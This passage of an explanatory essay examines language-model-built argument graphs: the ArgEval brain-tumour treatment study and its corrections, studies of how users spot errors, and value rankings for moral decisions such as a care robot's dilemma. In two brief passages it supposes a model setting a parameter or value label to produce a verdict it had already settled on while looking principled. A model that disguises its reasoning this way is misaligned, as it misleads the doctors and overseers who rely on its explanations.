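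One example is a paragraph arguing that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The graph contains six statements from the paragraph and two that the model added to complete the reasoning, one of them that the teacher must follow the board's priorities. A reader can check the six against the text, but has to judge the other two by whether the writer would have accepted them.

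Every argument in an ArgLLM is like those two additions, except that there is no writer. Other argument-graph systems fall in between:

| System | What a reader can compare the graph with | What remains the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs | Nothing in the system itself | The arguments and scores |
| Qnt-Arg, for debates | The transcript | Added reasons, scores |
| ArgRAG | The retrieved passages | The labels on the links |
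| Treatment system of Dejl and colleagues | The clinical guidelines | The scores, and the reading of each patient's description |

A source text also makes omissions easier to notice, since someone who has read a debate transcript can tell if the graph leaves out one side's best point.

The source text does not determine the scores. The paragraph about the teacher presents the college's fear of losing fees as a reason, and careful readers could agree on that, but nothing in the paragraph justifies scoring the reason 0.7 instead of 0.6. Pirozelli and colleagues' graphs have no strengths, so DF-QuAD could not compute a verdict from one unless scores were added.

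## A case report: treatment recommendations for brain tumours

Dejl and colleagues published an example in which they corrected wrong advice that their treatment system, ArgEval, gave about one patient. They then measured how the corrections changed its advice across their whole test. A reader can trace the errors in the example back to the steps that caused them.

ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It attaches a condition to every argument in a treatment's general graph so it can reuse the graph for every patient.

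### Building a graph once and reusing it

ArgEval's arguments come from four clinical guidelines. The researchers picked out the pages on glioblastoma by hand, and a language model merged related passages and discarded irrelevant ones, leaving 67 passages. The model then listed the 179 treatments in these passages. The researchers kept the nine single treatments (not combinations) that appear in at least three guidelines: surgery, two radiotherapy schedules, electric field therapy and five drug treatments.

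For each treatment, the model reads the relevant passages and writes arguments for and against recommending it, stating in plain words which patients each argument applies to. Further prompts score each argument and turn its condition into a formal rule about named parameters, such as age. In some versions, the model also follows a template that the researchers developed with a medical expert. Its questions include whether the patient has a contraindication and whether a better alternative exists.

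For each new patient, a model fills in the parameters from the description. Ordinary software then removes every argument whose condition fails, along with any arguments beneath it, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

| Step | What decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting passages | Language model, after the researchers chose the pages | Once |
| Listing treatments | Language model, then the researchers' filter | Once |
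| Writing arguments and their conditions | Language model | Once per treatment |
| Scoring arguments | Language model | Once per argument |
| Writing formal rules and defining parameters | Language model | Once per argument |
| Reading the patient's description | Language model | Once per patient |
| Removing arguments | Software | For every patient and treatment |
| Computing the score | DF-QuAD | For every patient and treatment |

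A language model therefore makes a decision at six of the eight steps, but it has any information about the patient at only one of them.

The formal rules need checking too. One argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical brain area or if the patient scores 49 or less on the Karnofsky scale, which rates from 0 to 100 how well patients manage daily life. The published rule is written in JSON Schema, a standard format in which a missing value passes this kind of check. The argument would therefore count against surgery whenever the model failed to record one of the two values, unless another part of the software prevents this.

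### The example patient

The patient is the 85-year-old man mentioned earlier, who has a tumour in the thalamus and a Karnofsky score of 90. The surgery graph has a neutral root score of 0.5 and four arguments:

| Argument | Base score | Applies if | Applies here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole visible tumour improves survival | 0.80 (support) | High-grade tumour, safe to remove, Karnofsky score of 70 or more | No |
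| Surgery is the standard first treatment | 0.80 (support) | High-grade tumour, safe to remove | No |
| Doctors should take a biopsy instead when the location makes removal unsafe | 0.88 (attack) | Critical brain area involved, or Karnofsky score of 49 or less | Yes |
| Trials in elderly patients found no survival advantage over biopsy | 0.70 (attack) | High-grade tumour, aged 65 or over | Yes |

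Only the attackers remain, and their combined strength is 1 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.964. The final score for surgery is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.018, which the paper rounds to 0.02.

The model has to infer from the word "thalamus" whether surgeons can safely remove the tumour and whether it involves a critical area. The same four arguments give very different scores depending on what it infers:

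| Critical area involved | Safe to remove | Score for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.63 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.498 |
| No | No | 0.15 |
| Yes | No | 0.02 |

"Safe to remove" is almost the treatment decision itself. A model biased towards or against surgery for some unstated reason could set this one parameter to match, and the rest of the calculation would produce a recommendation in line with that bias.

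### The test on 360 invented patients

An oncologist chose four characteristics that strongly affect treatment: age, Karnofsky score, tumour location and MGMT methylation, a chemical marker that helps predict whether chemotherapy will work. The researchers added the patient's sex, which normally doesn't affect the choice of treatment. Combining the chosen values in every possible way gave 360 patients, and a language model wrote a short description of each. For each patient, an algorithm then labelled nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which made 3,240 labels. The oncologist had advised on the algorithm's rules and reviewed them.

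The researchers tested two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The plain models scored each treatment from 0 to 1 based on the guideline passages and the patient's description. An adapted ArgLLM built a new graph for every patient and treatment. The researchers ran eight versions of ArgEval per model, with one or two layers of arguments, with or without the template, and with a neutral or an estimated root. The table gives the average share of scores that matched the labels, with the range across versions in brackets.

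| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Adapted ArgLLM, neutral root | 86.5% (86.1–86.8) | 85.0% (83.7–86.2) |
| Adapted ArgLLM, estimated root | 84.4% (84.3–84.4) | 83.2% (82.2–84.2) |
| ArgEval, neutral root | 76.0% (69.1–84.9) | 85.3% (78.9–88.2) |
| ArgEval, estimated root | 58.8% (44.3–69.2) | 72.2% (62.8–76.9) |

The best versions of ArgEval did about as well as the plain models, but only two of the sixteen versions beat the plain version of the same model, both using Qwen. The researchers identified these two from the same test results, so they might not do better than the plain version on a new set of patients.

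The results also varied a lot for no obvious reason. With gpt-oss-20b and a neutral root, adding the template raised the match rate by 11 points in one-layer graphs and lowered it by 15 points in two-layer graphs. With Qwen, both effects went the other way. Chance may explain much of this variation. Each version uses only nine graphs, and the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so one badly written argument can spoil the advice for hundreds of patients. For the same reason, the 3,240 labels are much weaker evidence than 3,240 independent decisions would be.

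Estimating the root's score made ArgEval worse in all eight comparisons, by 15 points on average, although it had helped the original ArgLLMs on true-or-false claims. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The model scores the root before it knows anything about the patient, so the arguments have to outweigh a score based on patients in general. If none of the arguments apply, that score alone determines the recommendation.

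Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted matches. A "recommended" label matched scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" matched 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" matched 0 to 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 therefore seems to match all three labels, so a system that always gave 0.5 would be counted as correct every time. ArgEval with a neutral root gives 0.5 whenever no argument applies.

The researchers also measured how well each version ranked the treatments from most to least suitable, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The two kinds of root scored almost the same for gpt-oss-20b (0.923 with a neutral root and 0.925 with an estimated one). For Qwen, the neutral root was still clearly better, scoring 0.967 against 0.908.

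ArgEval needed much less computation. Even its highest text output was less than half the lowest for a plain model, and about a ninth of the lowest for an adapted ArgLLM. This count includes building the nine graphs but not listing the treatments. Since ArgEval builds its graphs only once, the difference would grow with the number of patients.

### Correcting the advice

For the correction example, Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a version with moderate performance. It used gpt-oss-20b, one layer of arguments, the template and a neutral root, and it matched 80.1% of the labels. These were its top five recommendations for the 85-year-old, before and after the corrections:

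| Treatment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, 40 Gy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Radiotherapy, 60 Gy | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Surgery | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Temozolomide (chemotherapy) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Electric field therapy | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(Gy stands for gray, the unit of radiation dose.) Surgery and the higher dose of radiotherapy both ranked above temozolomide, although both were labelled unsuitable for this patient.

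The problem with the higher dose lay in the scores. Two arguments correctly objected that the lower dose usually suits elderly patients better. Four others argued that the higher dose suits patients who are otherwise in good condition, and together they narrowly outweighed the objections. The researchers changed all six scores:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four supporters | 0.93, 0.92, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.75 each |
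| Two attackers | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| Pooled support | 0.9999 | 0.9961 |
| Pooled attack | 0.9700 | 0.9970 |
| Final score | 0.515 | 0.4995 |

Six changes, some as large as 0.18, changed the score by only about 0.015 because both pools were already close to 1, where changes barely affect DF-QuAD's output. Lowering only the four supporters would have left the score at 0.513, and raising only the two attackers would have left it just above 0.5. A doctor who rejected and deleted any two of the four supporting arguments would still have seen a score above 0.5.

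The new scores don't show why the advice was wrong. The supporting arguments had four different scores and now all have 0.75, which looks more like a number chosen because it gave the right answer than a judgement on each argument. Adding an age limit to their conditions would have recorded the medical reason directly. The change probably does little harm elsewhere, though. If the two objections apply only to elderly patients, a younger patient who meets the supporting arguments' conditions still gets a score of about 0.998.

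Small differences also decided the ranking, with second and fifth place only about 0.03 apart in ArgEval's original advice. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose argument graphs as a general way to rank options such as treatments. They say such rankings should be stable under small changes in scores, but consider it unclear whether existing formulas ensure this.

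The score for surgery needed a different fix. The graph already contained arguments about unsafe operations, with suitable conditions, but the model reading the description hadn't inferred that those conditions applied to a tumour in the thalamus. Dejl and colleagues therefore clarified two definitions in the list of parameters. Under the new definitions, surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour that has infiltrated "deep midline structures such as the thalamus", and the critical brain areas include the thalamus and the brainstem. The score then fell to 0.02. The calculation for the example patient therefore depends on an inference that the model made only after the researchers had spelled it out.

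No combination of the four published arguments produces the original 0.51 for surgery, so the published graph presumably leaves out something that affected the first result.

Across all 360 patients, the two repairs raised the match rate from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 labels, only two of which belonged to the example patient. The ranking measure rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The corrected system did better than every other method that used gpt-oss-20b, but it beat the plain model by only about three labels out of 3,240.

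### What each side can take from the correction

Defenders of argument graphs can point out that the researchers found and fixed two specific faults, and that the fixes improved the advice for other patients. If a plain model gives surgery a score of 0.51, a doctor has nothing to inspect and correct. Reusing graphs also makes review practical, because an oncologist could read nine graphs but not the 3,240 that the adapted ArgLLM produced. Someone checking for sex discrimination could search the conditions for any mention of sex. If none mention it, sex could affect the advice only through how the model reads the description, which researchers can test by changing the sex and comparing the parameters.

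Critics can point out that the formula made neither error. The model had set the scores for the higher dose, and it had misread the patient, which left the wrong arguments in the surgery graph. Both mistakes occurred in the graph-building step, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The graph that gave surgery 0.51 was faithful by construction, but the calculation it showed treated the patient's tumour as safe to remove. The researchers knew the result was wrong because they had the labels.

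The surgery repair also gives critics reason to question how much the graph contributed. Changing a definition changes an instruction to a language model, so the proved contestability properties don't cover the effect of the change. The new wording might alter how the model reads other patients in unintended ways. A developer could also add the same sentence about the thalamus to a plain model's prompt, but the paper doesn't test this. Without that comparison, the 7.7-point gain shows that a correction to ArgEval can carry over to other patients, but not that ArgEval is easier to correct than a plain model. The graph's more distinctive contribution was probably to show that the arguments were sound and the error was in how the patient was read.

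The example has other limits. The researchers chose the patient, made the corrections themselves and measured the gain on data that included the same patient. Leaving him out would hardly change the figures, but many of the other patients closely resemble him. The test data include only three tumour locations, so a definition that mentions the thalamus directly concerns 120 of the 360 patients, and one that also mentions the brainstem concerns 240. In a stronger test, doctors who hadn't seen the labels would correct the system on a few patients, and the researchers would then measure the effect on real patients from another hospital.

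### Whether people find the errors

No published study appears to have tested whether people who see a scored argument graph find its errors or trust it to the right degree. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies of ArgEval to future work. Dejl and colleagues also limit the graphs in ArgLLM-App to two layers to avoid overloading users, but report no test with users.

In the closest experiment, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people solved puzzles with the help of a language model's reasoning, shown either as text or as a graph of supporting and opposing statements without scores. Both versions had the same content. Participants answered each of 15 questions, read the reasoning and could then change their answer. On five questions, the reasoning defended a wrong answer.

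The map's effect depended on the kind of puzzle. On logic puzzles in words, people with the map followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people with the text, and rejected it in favour of the right answer 13 points more often. The gains came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On puzzles made of visual patterns, people with the map rejected wrong reasoning in favour of the right answer 23 points less often.

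People found the map less satisfying than text on the word puzzles, where it helped them, and more satisfying on the visual puzzles, where it misled them. Asking doctors whether they like an argument graph would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

The word puzzle results are encouraging for argument graphs, but a puzzle contains everything a reader needs to spot a false step, and ArgEval's task does not. In the graph for the higher dose of radiotherapy, every sentence could be true and the advice still wrong, because the error lay in the weights. A reader had to know that surgeons usually can't remove a tumour from the thalamus to spot the error in the surgery graph.

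Physicians' opinions of argument-style explanations are mixed. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to rate explanations of diagnoses for ten real patients who had lost consciousness. The explanations were short sentences built from templates, such as one naming two features that made a diagnosis likely. The physicians found them moderately to very easy to understand, but most would not have used anything similar to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the diagnosis was.

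ArgEval gives every treatment a score, but the score doesn't measure how often the advice is right. A doctor could easily misread the 0.99 for the lower dose of radiotherapy as meaning that the advice is right 99% of the time.

ArgEval's mistakes would be a good basis for an experiment. Researchers could show one group of oncologists the uncorrected graphs for the 85-year-old, show a second group the plain model's scores and reasoning, and ask both what they would recommend. They could then count how many in each group rejected surgery, and how many in the first group traced the error to the reading of the tumour's location.

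## Moral decisions, where a score is a value judgement

The researchers who corrected ArgEval knew its advice was wrong because they had labels for the right treatments. Most moral questions have no such labels. People can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what somebody should do, so researchers can't check a moral score by counting how often it leads to the right verdict.

The 85% next to "Kepler's works were once controversial" is at least partly an estimate of something a historian could look up, but scores in a moral decision weigh values against each other. If a model scores an argument from privacy at 0.8 and an argument from safety at 0.6, the formula's verdict favours privacy. The model may have produced the 0.8 for another reason, such as how clearly somebody asked for privacy, but the verdict is the same as if it had ranked privacy above safety. The objection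 that the unexplained step has only moved is stronger in ethics, because weighing the values is most of the moral decision and the model does it before the formula runs.

### A care robot with scored arguments

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly patient at home. The patient falls, seems unhurt, and asks the robot not to tell the family. The claim at the root of the graph is "The robot should tell the family", with a neutral root score and one argument on each side:

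- "The family could help prevent a worse fall" supports the claim, with a score of 0.6.
- "The patient wants to keep the fall private" attacks it, with a score of 0.8.

DF-QuAD gives the claim a score of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the verdict is False and the robot does not tell the family. If the model had swapped the two scores, the claim would have ended at 0.6 and the robot would have told the family, even though the fall, the patient and the family were the same.

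A user who wants to dispute the 0.8 has to guess what it measures. It could be how certain the patient's wish is, how badly telling the family would violate it, or how much privacy matters compared with other things. Evidence could help settle the first two, but not the third.

The ranking of values in a scored graph also depends on how many arguments the model writes for each value. Suppose it adds a second safety argument, "The fall may be a symptom that a doctor should see", also scored at 0.6. The two safety arguments pool to 0.84, which is more than the privacy argument's 0.8, so the claim rises to 0.52 and the robot tells the family, even though each safety argument is still weaker than the privacy argument. This would surprise a user who took the original scores to mean that privacy comes first.

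Ties raise a similar problem. If both original arguments score 0.7, the claim's score stays at 0.5, the verdict is False and the robot keeps quiet. If the developer had worded the claim as "The robot should keep the fall private", the same tie would make it False, and the robot would tell the family.

### The same dilemma with a stated ranking

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Trevor Bench-Capon of the University of Liverpool proposed writing the ranking down separately from the arguments. His starting point was that people often disagree without either side making a mistake. For example, two people may agree that higher taxes would promote equality, that lower taxes would promote enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still disagree about taxes because they differ on which matters more.

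A value-based argumentation framework has arguments and attacks, but no supports or scores. Each argument is labelled with the value it promotes or defends. The framework also has a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It therefore succeeds when both arguments have the same value, or when the audience has not ranked one value above the other.

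Software can then work out which arguments to accept by accepting every argument that faces no successful attack, removing the arguments that these defeat, and repeating with the rest. Bench-Capon proved that if no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, an audience that ranks all the values gets exactly one set of accepted arguments.

In the care robot's case, the argument for telling the family promotes safety and the argument for keeping quiet promotes privacy. They attack each other, because the robot can't do both.

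| Ranking | Safety's attack on privacy | Privacy's attack on safety | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy above safety | Fails | Succeeds | Keeps the fall private |
| Safety above privacy | Succeeds | Fails | Tells the family |
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | No decision |

Reversing the ranking reverses the verdict, as reversing the scores did. But the ranking is now stated separately, and the patient or the care provider could set it before any fall happens. Without a ranking, the framework allows either action and gives no reason to prefer one, whereas a scored graph would still have returned a verdict.

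The ranking is also stricter than scores. If privacy comes first, neither ten safety arguments nor a suspected skull fracture can defeat one privacy argument. Few people hold such an absolute view. Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, notes that formal models usually compare values either qualitatively or quantitatively. Rankings are easier to state, but numbers make trade-offs easier.

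In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues present a framework that lets designers make exceptions to a ranking by attaching conditions to it. A more specific set of conditions overrides a more general one. For example, a care provider could put privacy first by default but safety first if the patient has hit their head. Suppose it also puts privacy first if the patient has signed a refusal of contact. If both are true of a patient, neither exception is more specific than the other, and the framework has no rule for combining them. Someone would have to write that rule, which would mean deciding the hard case openly.

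### Conclusions that survive every ranking

Some arguments win whichever value comes first. Bench-Capon's example is a legal puzzle about two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, so he enters Carla's house while she is out and takes some of hers. The arguments are:

- A: Hal may use another person's property to save his life (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights (property). This attacks A.
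- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property). This attacks B.
- D: Somebody too poor to pay should still be able to take the insulin, so Hal need not compensate her (life). This attacks C.

| Arguments in the graph | Accepted if life comes first | Accepted if property comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A and C | A and C |
| A, B, C and D | A, B and D | A, C and D |

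With only the first three arguments, people who rank life and property differently should still agree that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. This is useful in a public dispute because it separates the questions that depend on the ranking from those that don't. A scored graph can't show this separation with a single set of scores.

The table also shows that the result depends on which arguments are in the graph. Without D, the duty to pay seems to hold however the values are ranked, but adding D makes it depend on the ranking. If a language model had built the graph and left D out, no change to the ranking would have revealed the omission.

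Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a value that every audience must rank highest. Someone who argues that Hal endangered Carla's life has to give up that argument if she had plenty of insulin, however highly they value life. In the robot's case, the fact that the family lives abroad and can't arrange help would defeat the safety argument under every ranking, so the robot should keep the fall private even if safety comes first.

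### What the model still decides

If a language model builds such a framework, a person can rank the values instead of the model, but the model still writes the arguments and labels them with values.

The value a model assigns to an argument can by itself change the verdict. Suppose a care provider ranks independence first, privacy second and safety third, and the model's argument for telling the family is "Another fall could force the patient to move into a home". If the model labels this argument "safety", the privacy argument defeats it and the robot keeps quiet, but if the model labels it "independence", it defeats the privacy argument and the robot tells the family. Both labels are reasonable, and the framework allows only one value per argument. A system that had already settled on telling the family could therefore choose the label that produces that verdict.

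The "fact" label is the most powerful because an argument with that label can defeat any argument about values. If a model labelled "The patient is too confused to decide" as a fact, the case would be decided against the patient's wishes however the values were ranked. Yet whether the patient is too confused is partly a medical judgement and partly a moral one about when to override a patient's wishes.

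Labels are still easier to check than scores. A reader can see that the model chose "safety" and argue for "independence", but few people could say why a score should have been 0.7 instead of 0.8.

Research on models' moral reasoning suggests that they struggle to connect values to cases. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, divide this reasoning into two steps. A model first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then checks the possible actions and their consequences against that precept. The open models they tested were weakest at producing the precepts. For the robot, "respect privacy" could become "do not repeat what the patient said in confidence", which forbids telling the family, or "do not give medical details to strangers", which does not.

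There is less evidence about whether models leave out important arguments. *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers with experts' opinions on 51 research ethics cases. When listing the key factors, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 out of 1 for similarity to the experts. The score measures similarity in wording and meaning, so a model could omit the decisive factor and score almost as well. The models are also old now.

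### The rankings that models bring

If nobody states a ranking, a scored graph uses whatever preferences the model has. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) looked for such preferences in 20 models, using 1,730 dilemmas between two good values. Two language models wrote the dilemmas. In one dilemma, similar to the robot's problem, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must decide whether to protect his secret.

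Yuan and colleagues put each dilemma to the models in four ways, changing the order of the options and the form of the question. They counted only cases in which a model chose the same action all four times, and left out nine models that rarely did so. In the remaining cases, the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, long-term over short-term benefits 84%, and the community over the individual 72%. These figures overstate how settled the models' preferences were, because they exclude every dilemma on which a model's choice varied. But such a strong preference for truth could easily affect the scores in the robot's graph without appearing in any argument.

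It is unclear whether newer models have a ranking at all. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations involved principles such as physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking can represent its choices.

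Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, a single ranking agreed with the model's choice at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 sets met a stricter 90% threshold, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those. Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For Grok, one reversal moved violations of physical care from the worst of seven kinds to the second least bad.

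Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the model's ranking in any single set, so an auditor who reported only the average would describe priorities that these models did not apply in any set.

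The models answered without reasoning first and might be steadier if they could reason. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options. But *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), an earlier study with a different design, also found that models' preferences shifted with context and sometimes formed cycles.

These results expose a weakness of scored graphs. Numerical scores always form a ranking, so if the privacy argument gets 0.8, a fairness argument 0.7 and the safety argument 0.6, the graph appears to contain a consistent set of priorities, even if the model's pairwise comparisons of the same values would contradict them. A developer who used a model to rank the values for a value-based framework, one pair at a time, would at least discover any cycle in the preferences, because Bench-Capon's definition does not allow one.

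People can avoid the problem by ranking the values themselves. Yuan and colleagues found that telling models explicitly that, for example, truth is more important than loyalty guided their choices better than giving them examples. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, report that prompts containing value systems and ethical theories made models' judgements more consistent.

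But a model can misapply a ranking in its prompt. *CLASH* (2025) tested models on 345 long dilemmas written by people, each with descriptions of characters who hold different values. Accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points when a character's values changed over time. A value-based framework avoids part of this risk because software applies the ranking. If the care provider changes its priorities, the software recomputes the verdict from the same arguments and labels.

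### Language models and formal rules in ethics

It is unclear whether anyone has built and tested a complete system for moral decisions in which a language model writes the arguments and a formal semantics evaluates them, though the parts exist separately. Han and colleagues point out that an argument-graph system can take its strengths or preferences from the model's output, from fixed values or from explicit priorities. They describe a fact-checking system, ArgCheck, that uses priorities among sources to decide which evidence to accept. Replacing the priorities among sources with priorities among values would give something close to Bench-Capon's framework.

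McKinlay and colleagues present a formal framework that, they say, expresses an agent's values in a form people can interpret and can explain how each option supports those values. Their example is a garden sprinkler that has to balance keeping plants healthy against saving water. The designers specify the values, the measurable features that represent them and the priorities, so the explanation leaves little out. A care robot would need far more of these, and if a language model wrote them, that step would again be unexplained.

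*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) combines a language model with a formal check, but applies the check only to the dilemmas. The model extracted conflicts between two duties from classic novels and other literary works. The solver Z3 then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. The robot's dilemma would pass too, since the robot can tell the family or keep the secret, but not both. The check doesn't show which duty should take priority.

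The researchers then trained a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, to write better moral arguments. It wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for those it judged best. Its judgements were reasonable, matching people's ratings of a separate set of arguments 78.5% of the time, counting only pairs where it chose the same argument in both orders.

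Training made the model more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The fables are a rare case with something like an answer key, and the model got slightly worse on them. This result comes from one small model, and no formula computed its verdicts, but it is evidence against using the quality of moral arguments as a substitute for an answer key. A scorer could agree with people about which arguments are good, and give the same scores every time, without leading to better moral decisions.

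### Disputing a value in public

Defenders of argument graphs can reply that disagreement about values is a reason to display those values. If a robot keeps a patient's fall private and its record contains "privacy 0.8, safety 0.6" or "privacy above safety", the family can object to that specific score or ranking. A free-text answer might mention both privacy and safety and conclude that "on balance" the robot should respect the patient's wishes. To find out how the model weighed the two, someone would have to vary the case many times and see when the answer changed. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) makes a related case for structured argument between people and language models when decisions have ethical consequences.

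The reply is strongest for a stated ranking of values. People can ask why a care provider puts privacy above safety without knowing how the model works, and a regulator could require the same ranking in every home. The ranking could justify the decision even if it didn't explain why the model wrote those arguments or chose those labels. A developer could also ask a chatbot to state its ranking at the start of a free-text answer, but nothing would force the rest of the answer to follow it.

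The reply is weaker for scores. People can see a score without realising that it contains a value judgement, and a family that read 0.8 as a measure of evidence might not think to dispute it. The developer could label the scores as judgements of importance, or separate the importance of each value from the strength of the evidence. Reviewers could also compare scores across cases. If privacy got 0.8 when a patient hid a fall from a daughter and 0.5 when another hid one from a son, they could ask why.

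Public dispute also raises the question of whose ranking the robot should use. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based argumentation*, assume that different audiences have different preferences. Software could compute the verdict under the patient's ranking and under the family's, and show that the verdicts differ. The robot can act on only one of them, so somebody has to decide whose ranking should govern information about the patient's own body.
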